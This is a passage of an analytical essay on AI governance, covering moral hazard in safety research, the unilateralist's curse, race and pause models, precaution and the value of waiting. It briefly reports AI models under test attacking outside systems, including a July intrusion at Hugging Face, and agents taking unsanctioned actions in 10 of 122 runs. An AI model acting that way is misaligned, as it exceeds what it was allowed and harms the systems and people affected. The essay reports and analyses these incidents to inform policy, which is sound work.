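In both cases, the developer quadruples its scale and total harm doubles. Safety research still benefits society if the developer pays for all the harm, because the benefits rise by more than the harm, but it leaves society worse off if the developer pays for only a quarter. The two kinds of moral hazard therefore reinforce each other, and safety research is most likely to leave society worse off when other people bear the losses.

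The numbers are only an illustration, and the square root makes this developer unusually eager to expand. A real developer also has to find chips, electricity and money. If one of these, or a legal limit, had kept the scale at 16, the same safety research would have cut the expected harm from $160 billion to $80 billion. This is an argument for limiting capability research while safety research continues, since a limit on scale keeps the developer from offsetting the safety gain by expanding.

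Formal models of AI races add competitive pressure. In a well-known model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Precautions in this model never help a team win, but safety work in real companies often improves the product, which gives them a commercial reason to do it but also helps them build more powerful systems.

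Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Researchers interested in safety helped develop the method as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, has defended the work partly by arguing that researchers need basic solutions before they can make progress on harder safety problems. It is hard to say how much the method sped up AI progress, since companies had strong reasons to develop something similar anyway.

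Progress in capability can also be mistaken for progress in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general capabilities. A developer could cite such scores as evidence that its next model is safer when they mostly show that it is more capable. That would encourage the misplaced confidence that makes risk compensation dangerous.

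Many safety policies deliberately allow a developer to proceed past a capability threshold if it has done the required safety work. This is reasonable if the safeguards work as well as the developer believes. If the developer overestimates them, it will take on more risk than it intended, and possibly nobody will notice until a more capable model tests the safeguards.

### The hope that AI will make AI safe

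Some developers expect AI itself to do much of the remaining safety research. In 2023, OpenAI announced a plan to build an automated researcher with roughly human-level ability and use it to work on aligning much more capable systems. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

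Using AI for safety research is a more troubling remedy than geoengineering. A developer has to build a more capable model before that model can do better safety research, whereas a government can study reflective particles without burning more coal. The hope for a remedy can therefore become a reason to build more capable models faster. A developer may also find it hard to check the results if it doesn't yet know whether it can trust the model that produced them.

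But the plan could work, and a developer that refused to use capable models for safety research would give up a potentially large source of help. If the developer uses the new model mainly for safety research and waits for results before building a more capable one, safety research at least has a chance to catch up. Anthropic's 14-day period before using a new model to build its successor is a small version of this approach. If the developer uses the model equally for safety and capability research, progress in capability may offset the benefit.

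### Would it be better to hold back safety research?

One objection is that withholding safety research would be worse, because competition and demand for AI would still push developers towards larger models. If scale were going to triple anyway, halving the risk per unit of scale would leave total risk at one and a half times its original level instead of three times. Safety research increases total risk only if it causes enough additional expansion to outweigh the reduction in risk per unit.

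Wagner and Merk point out in *The Hazard of Environmental Morality* that people have used the moral hazard argument against universal health care and, in the 1990s, against adapting to climate change. Denying people treatment to encourage healthier living would hurt many who had done nothing reckless. Similarly, an unsafe AI model would hurt the public, which had no say in how fast the developer moved. The policymakers in the laboratory game also held back a useful remedy because they wrongly expected others to relax.

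Restraint makes sense in narrower cases. A safety technique that mainly makes a model more useful deserves less credit as safety work, and a developer might reasonably delay publishing it. Researchers can also prioritise work that reveals danger over work that makes danger look manageable. For example, a better test for hidden misbehaviour may persuade a developer to stop, and it is useful even if scale doesn't change.

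### The missing evidence about developers

Nearly all of the experimental evidence concerns members of the public or students, but a small number of executives decide how fast frontier AI advances. The games also leave out the economic side of the problem, because players who relied on a failed technology lost their own tokens along with everyone else's. A closer test for AI would let players earn money by expanding a risky project, make outsiders bear most of the losses, and then offer them an imperfect safety improvement.

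Interviews with developers would not settle the question either. *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2018) notes that geoengineering experts had seemed highly reflective about risk in interviews, which implied that they were unlikely to neglect cutting emissions, but that nobody had tested this. AI executives also talk a great deal about risk, but their statements don't show whether a new safety technique leads them to approve a larger training run than they otherwise would have.

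Company records could help to show whether research into powerful AI creates moral hazard. Researchers would need to know the planned size and date of each run, the developer's estimate of the risk, and what changed after a safety technique became available. They would also need to know how much computing power went to safety research, because public promises are a poor guide. Even the July attack does not settle the question, because nobody has shown whether confidence in the safeguards made OpenAI's staff less careful or they misjudged the alert in June for other reasons.

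An embedded evaluator could collect evidence of risk compensation while developers were still making decisions. Before each safety project, it would help if developers wrote down how large a training run they would approve if the project failed and how large if it succeeded. The difference would be a direct estimate of risk compensation, although developers might choose their answers carefully if they knew a regulator would read them.

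## Why might one actor go ahead when most would not?

Even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused could go ahead with a harmful project because it misjudged it. The more developers there are who can each go ahead alone, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse.

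In their model, every actor wants what is best for everyone, and the estimates have no built-in bias. In practice, a country or company may also go ahead because it gains from something that harms others, or because it expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Sharing evidence can correct honest mistakes, but it does much less to resolve conflicting interests or slow a race.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose a project's true value is −1, where a negative value means it does more harm than good. No one knows the true value, so each actor estimates it and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the errors in these estimates are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, an actor wrongly goes ahead only when its error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time.

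If five actors make independent estimates, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82%. More generally, if each actor holds back with probability *q*, at least one of *N* actors goes ahead with probability 1 − *q*^*N*, which gets closer to 100% with every extra actor. The actor with the highest estimate decides the outcome, even though the average of many independent estimates is usually quite accurate.

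In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but one person's decision was enough, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Real judgments are rarely fully independent. AI developers read the same research, hire from one another and run similar tests, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The table shows the chance that the harmful project goes ahead when the actors' errors are unrelated, partly related or identical.

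| Actors' errors | One actor decides | Any one of five can go ahead | Any one of ten can go ahead | A majority of five decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, because ten actors who think alike provide fewer than ten separate chances for a mistake. But correlated errors also make voting less useful, because a majority won't overrule a mistake that most of the actors share.

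In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas add that if actors are optimistic by nature, even a lone actor is likely to go ahead when it should not. They treat this as a separate problem from the curse. It may be the larger problem for AI companies, since there are few of them and they have strong reasons to think well of their own projects.

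### Possible remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could go ahead alone should reduce their willingness to do so just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often.

The most direct way to follow the principle is to share evidence. If the five actors in the example averaged their independent estimates and acted on the result, they would go ahead wrongly only about 1% of the time. However, people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The disagreement can also be about whether to share, as when a scientist wants to publish a dangerous discovery.

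An actor can also allow for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. It can estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it, since its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. Suppose the true values of projects and the errors in actors' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With four actors, the best rule is for each to go ahead only if its estimate is above 1. Compared with going ahead on any positive estimate, this reduces the chance that anyone pursues a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But each actor has to know roughly how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this carefully.

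Actors can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may act, the chance of a mistake falls back to 16%, and a majority vote lowers it further. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, in which biologists waited until they could decide jointly. Deferring to national law works less well for research that affects the whole world, because the country with the most favourable view of the research is the most likely to allow it.

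Any vote also requires deciding who gets to vote. If only those able to go ahead could vote, people who never built the capability because they thought it was too dangerous would be left out. In AI, the voters would be the handful of companies that chose to train frontier models, although the results could affect everyone.

The main objection to the principle is that past experience does not clearly support conformity. As a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out, Bostrom and colleagues concede this themselves. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggest that past societies were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may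 have partly corrected for this.

Conformity can also help groups that do harm. The 2013 paper gives the example of a criminal cartel that would fall apart if its members acted independently. An agreement among the largest AI companies to hold back could likewise protect them from newer competitors, so outsiders would need some way to tell whether the companies were being cautious or colluding to limit competition.

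In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions already limit the damage in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, and he gives the example of future AI, which combines new technology, weak regulation and a small chance of extreme harm. The attack on Hugging Face supports his point, because the testing itself caused the harm.

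### Vetoes

The same mathematics works in reverse when any one actor can stop a project. Suppose the project is worth +1 and each of five actors will veto it if they estimate its value as negative. With the same errors in their estimates, at least one actor will veto this good project 58% of the time. A majority vote would block it only 3% of the time, so the problem is the individual veto rather than the number of people consulted.

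This is a reason to be careful about approval systems in which several committees, regulators or communities must all say yes. Even if each is competent and acts in good faith, together they will refuse too many projects. That may be acceptable for an experiment that could start a pandemic, but it is harder to justify for a tuberculosis project or a harmless balloon flight.

A single developer can also prevent a pause by refusing to join, if the pause works only when every developer takes part. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only once all its signatories have ratified it, and note that any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution alone. A treaty on AI research would be easier to start if it took effect once enough of the important countries had joined, but those countries would have to accept that others were still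 outside it.

### The free-driver problem

Countries can want different things even when they agree on the facts. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) contrasts two problems in climate policy. The free-rider problem is that cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, and the world does too little. The free-driver problem is that cooling the planet with stratospheric particles might cost around $8 billion a year, which a single country could pay, so the world might do too much.

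If any country can cool the planet on its own, the one that wants the most cooling sets the level for all. Suppose five countries would prefer cooling of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 degree. Without an agreement, the country that wants 1 degree cools the planet by that much, and the other four get more than they wanted. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this can happen without anyone making a mistake, since 1 degree may be best for that country.

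Weitzman proposes a supermajority vote. If too much cooling does twice as much harm per degree as too little, the best amount for the group is 0.1 degrees. A two-thirds rule gives the same answer, because four of the five countries want at least 0.1 degrees but only three want 0.3. The rule doesn't require countries to divide up large costs, which is the hardest part of an agreement on emissions. Weitzman describes the model as exploratory and its assumptions as very strong.

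A country probably could not act alone. Weitzman himself writes that a medium-sized economy could do it "if unopposed", but other countries could oppose it in many ways, including sanctions and, in the extreme, force. They would also have time to respond, because the aircraft would have to keep flying to maintain the cooling. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a project with global effects over the world's objections, since countries usually settle such disputes through long negotiations. These doubts apply less to a great power that can resist pressure, but they suggest that a low price alone does not make unilateral action easy.

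### Races

In a race, everyone can understand the danger correctly and still go ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, the project has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of disaster.

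A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. What a team gets when a rival succeeds depends on the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, while at 1 it sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Each team then weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk if it wins. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity and *μ* measures how much capability varies between teams. (If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and the chance is zero.) A large *μ* makes the world safer, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. With *μ* set at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

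| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger in all these cases. Surprisingly, so does knowing how capable each team is. A team that knows it is behind takes more risks to catch up, as does a leader trying to stay ahead of a rival it knows is close. Public rankings of AI models could have this effect. The result doesn't cover knowledge of what could go wrong, so it is not an argument against reporting accidents.

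The model leaves out a great deal. For example, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several companies' test models attacked outside systems in 2026. It also doesn't allow the teams to make an agreement, although the paper recognises that an agreement could let them take more precautions than they would choose separately.

### When would two countries pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a country's own interests. It defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant areas. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes mainly from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

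In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both, and a winner that paused has none. The choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. There are four possible outcomes:

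| Outcome | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races |

Suppose two equally capable countries each value losing to the other at zero, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing. It will accept the 15% risk of catastrophe unless a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If a catastrophe is less bad than that, both countries will race.

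A country needs a much stronger reason to pause if the other is already racing. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win and create the risk itself. Pausing therefore makes sense only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in the Trust outcome, where an agreement could change what both do if each believed the other would keep it.

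Greater uncertainty about the technology lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the winner. A clear lead also makes a pause more likely, but only for the leader. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both countries behave alike, it will pause whatever the follower does once a catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. The follower keeps racing until that ratio reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the follower races, which is the Subversion outcome.

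If human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as a national victory is good, this model implies that both countries should already want to stop, even without a treaty. Governments evidently don't see it that way. They may think a catastrophe is much less likely than the 15% that Roussel and colleagues chose based on surveys of AI researchers. Or officials may be responding to elections and companies, which the model excludes by treating each country as a single rational actor.

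Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters from scientists and the creation of government safety institutes. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, before the current US administration took office, so it is a poor guide to what that administration would accept now.

### Which explanation fits AI?

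The unilateralist's curse fits the training of frontier models imperfectly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists shared goals, fallible judgment and independent decisions among the curse's conditions. AI developers are fallible, but they also compete for customers and investment and watch one another closely. There are also few of them, which lowers the risk. In the first example, the chance that someone wrongly goes ahead is 40% with three independent actors and 82% with ten.

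Frontier training is much more like a race than a free-driver problem, because it isn't yet cheap. Racing is most tempting when rivals are as close as the leading US developers are. The high cost of training keeps the number of teams down, which reduces the danger in the 2013 model. A race isn't inevitable even among close rivals, since some developers delayed work on their own in 2026.

Publishing model weights is a better example of the curse, because one developer can make an irreversible decision for everyone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. In August 2025, OpenAI tested an open-weight model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone do harm, and the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model.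 Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

Companies in several countries also make their own decisions about whether to publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes Alibaba and DeepSeek as mainly pursuing open weights, and France's Mistral AI as strongly committed to them. Their motives include national independence and commercial strategy as well as a belief in open science, so some of the disagreement comes from conflicting interests rather than honest differences of opinion. Even if all the other companies decided that a capability was too dangerous to publish, whether it was published would still depend on the most willing company.

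Methods also spread. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites DeepSeek's efficient training as evidence that large budgets and stocks of chips don't fully protect a leader's advantage. As training a model of a given ability gets cheaper, more actors can do it, and the problem becomes less like a race among a few and more like the unilateralist's curse or the free-driver problem. A limit on the largest training runs would therefore affect frontier capabilities more than those that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

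The spread of methods also weakens one reason to race. If rivals can copy, steal or rediscover a capability, the winner's advantage won't last long. In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the advantage of winning by 30% lowers the thresholds for equal rivals from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. But a short lead could be decisive if the winner quickly turned it into military power.

### The US-China objection

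The most common objection to American limits is that China would continue. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A related objection is that a pause by a careful developer could increase the total risk if a less careful one takes the lead.

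This is a serious objection to an unconditional pause by one country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds both countries or a delay short enough to keep most of the lead. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a country with a large lead is in the best position to pause. An agreement would still need a way to check that each side complied.

People also disagree about whether China is racing towards superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. It warns that the United States, if it provokes China into a race, could lose it, set off a conflict that might turn nuclear, or help create AI that nobody controls. Alibaba's investment plan is some evidence that China is racing, but it is one company's plan and not a national strategy.

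When Amodei urged a slower pace on September 12, 2026, President Trump played down calls for his administration to step in, saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). On that view, losing is worth very little, which makes racing more attractive in the models.

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing AI development, but also asked Washington for export restrictions and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. On September 14, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that all parties should work together on AI and criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's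 essay a plan to contain China.

The foreign ministry's reply left open whether China would slow down if the United States did. Chinese officials have shown some concern about the risks: President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a faster start on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But a country can support such measures and still build more powerful models as fast as it can.

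In Roussel and colleagues' model, chip restrictions may widen the American lead, which makes it safer for the United States to pause. But they may also increase hostility, which the model counts as part of the advantage of winning and which gives both sides more reason to race. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. The United States could offer China access to some chips in return for limits on large training runs, but it would then give up part of the lead that makes a pause less risky.

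## Does ignorance of the side effects justify limiting research?

Even if the United States, China and every AI company could agree to limit research, they would still have to decide whether a danger nobody has measured justifies doing so. Supporters of limits often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Economists treat the same problem as one of timing, and compare what people would learn by waiting with what they would lose.

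### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage that could be serious or irreversible. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring any particular action. A regulator applying it to AI could still allow a risky training run because the likely benefits outweighed the likely harms, but not merely because nobody had proved the harm.

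Under a strong precautionary principle, uncertainty is itself a reason to restrict an activity. For example, the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, calls for activities not to proceed where their possible adverse effects are not fully understood. Applied to AI, this rule would stop nearly all frontier training, since nobody fully understands a new model before it is trained and tested.

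In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI because of the possible risk of human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely. Even if courts accepted the duty, a government could fulfil it in many ways without stopping research.

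Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction. Training a more capable model might lead to a cyberattack, but not training it might leave flaws in hospital software undiscovered or delay a treatment. Nobody can rule out either harm, so a rule against every choice that might cause harm leaves no options. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

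The weak principle avoids this objection, but it gives a regulator little help in deciding what to do. Several philosophers have looked for an intermediate principle.

### When should the worst case decide?

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore reserves it for decisions that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

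- The threat is realistic and not just imaginable.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- People care little about what they might gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to an outcome that people cannot accept.

This partly answers Sunstein, because a far-fetched story about how delay might cause a disaster no longer counts as much as a realistic danger. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that scholars on all sides seem to agree that the threat must be realistic.

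Some threats from AI research are clearly realistic. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that a model under test can carry out a serious intrusion. The risk of extinction is more disputed. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but it is not evidence of how such a catastrophe would happen.

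There are no reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes, and estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to near certainty. Probabilities are easier to estimate for smaller accidents. AISI, for example, reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Where testers have counts like these, they can weigh harms against benefits and need worst-case reasoning less.

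The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI, because someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about what a more capable system might discover. But the size of the sacrifice depends on the limit, and a two-month delay gives up far less than a permanent ban. Most people could probably accept the smaller loss to avoid an outcome as bad as extinction.

The cautious option also has to guarantee a tolerable outcome, and a pause by one developer doesn't guarantee that if its competitors carry on. Gardiner's conditions therefore fit a short, widely shared delay before an unusually dangerous step much better than a long general ban or a pause by one company.

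The answer can depend on how people frame the decision. A 1% risk may seem small for a single training run, but if a hundred runs each carry that risk independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes wrong. A reviewer who considers each run separately could approve all hundred. Some philosophers doubt that any single formula can handle such problems. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's precautionary principle and argues that several different practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

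Daniel Steel, another philosopher, answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportional. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the reasons for it don't also count against it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly precaution that does the job. Under a rule that restricts anything with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe, a global AI ban that great powers enforced by threatening to bomb data centres would be inconsistent, because it has a plausible route to war. Live monitoring of test agents has no such route and costs much less than stopping the tests, so Steel's approach favours monitoring if it would contain the danger.

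*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses a more technical criticism by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argues that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent when it is made precise enough to serve as a decision rule. If Peterson is right, the principle might still work as it does in the Rio Declaration, as a rule about which excuses to reject. The decision whether to limit research would then depend on the value of waiting.

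### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to put a value on waiting when deciding whether to develop natural areas. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If people expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for a government that is neutral about risk and cares only about the average result.

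Suppose an AI system has a 98% chance of being safe and a 2% chance of being dangerous. Building it now is worth 10 if it is safe, but causes an irreversible loss of 200 if it is dangerous. Waiting reduces the gain to 9 but may reveal whether the system is safe.

| Choice | If safe (98%) | If dangerous (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +10 | −200 | 5.8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +9 | 0 | 8.82 |
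| Wait, learn nothing, then build | +9 | −200 | 4.82 |

If waiting reveals the truth with probability *q*, it is worth 4.82 + 4*q* on average, which is more than 5.8 when *q* is greater than about 0.25. A delay is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a one in four chance of settling the question, even though the system is almost certainly safe.

The case for waiting depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, building now would be worth 9.4 on average. Waiting could never be worth more than 8.82, even if it always revealed the truth. A higher risk strengthens the case for waiting. At 5%, building now loses 0.5 on average, so waiting is the best choice if it has any chance of revealing the truth.

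A delay in which nobody investigates anything has a *q* close to zero and wastes time. A regulator who orders a delay should therefore ask what the developer will test and which results would change the decision. Ignorance is also a poor reason for a delay unless there is some prospect of reducing it.

Arrow and Fisher's argument applies most simply when knowledge comes with time, but in AI much of it comes from building and testing systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology reveals more about it but risks irreversible harm, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after a technology has existed at a given scale for long enough, so scaling up quickly can leave them undetected.

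Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a ceiling on how far developers can scale up in each period. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it directly controlled the technology and moves the ceiling as it learns more. Developers can do anything they like below the ceiling without paying a tax.

The ceiling works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the developer is more willing to take risks than society and knows at least as much as the regulator. If it still goes slower than the ceiling allows, it has probably seen bad news or a good reason to keep its options open, and society benefits from its restraint too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the developer might learn, and that it is the only policy of this kind the regulator would have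 no reason to abandon later.

The proof requires a regulator that can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the ceiling. It doesn't establish where the ceiling should be, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate. They suggest AI may still be some distance from needing such a policy.

### How long should society wait?

Economic models can turn assumptions about risk into specific waiting times. Nobody knows the right numbers to put in, so the results are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

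*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more optimistic.

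In the main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not give it up. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is to let the industries with the least potential for harm adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

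In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a better technology should spread more slowly. The faster growth it brings makes a disaster worse, and also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The abstract of the published version limits this result to cases where the social damage is large.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. In their model, caution therefore never slows learning, which favours a long wait. They acknowledge that in practice early use might help people learn, and suggest that trying the technology in a few industries could be worthwhile. Because their model concerns adoption and not research, it is a better argument for keeping AI out of sensitive industries for a while than for stopping a training run.

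The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In a simple version of his model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have gained. They value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

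| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Income when they stop | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

Risk aversion measures how quickly extra income loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare, so people keep developing AI until they have taken a one in three chance of extinction. At 2 or 3, they soon have most of the welfare that income can provide and would rather not risk their lives for more. Economists cannot measure risk aversion precisely, yet small changes in it determine whether people race ahead or stop almost at once.

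People in the model accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because they then weigh lives against lives rather than against income. "The AI Dilemma", a forum post by Houlden (2024), extended Jones's work to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases where pausing was the best choice.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence. It compares humanity to a patient with a fatal illness who is considering a dangerous operation. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching lengthens the average remaining life of people alive today unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. This limit depends heavily on the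 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Each year of delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when another year of safety work would save fewer lives than the delay would cost. His basic formula gives these waiting times:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
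|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a risk of 20% to 18%. When safety progress is very slow, waiting is usually not worthwhile because it reduces the risk so little. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are warranted when progress is between these extremes and the initial risk is high.

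The formula overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives an average remaining life of 40 years. But Bostrom also writes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.76% of the world's population a year. With that death rate, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months when the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. The true wait would be somewhat shorter because today's population would age in the meantime, but it would probably still be several years.

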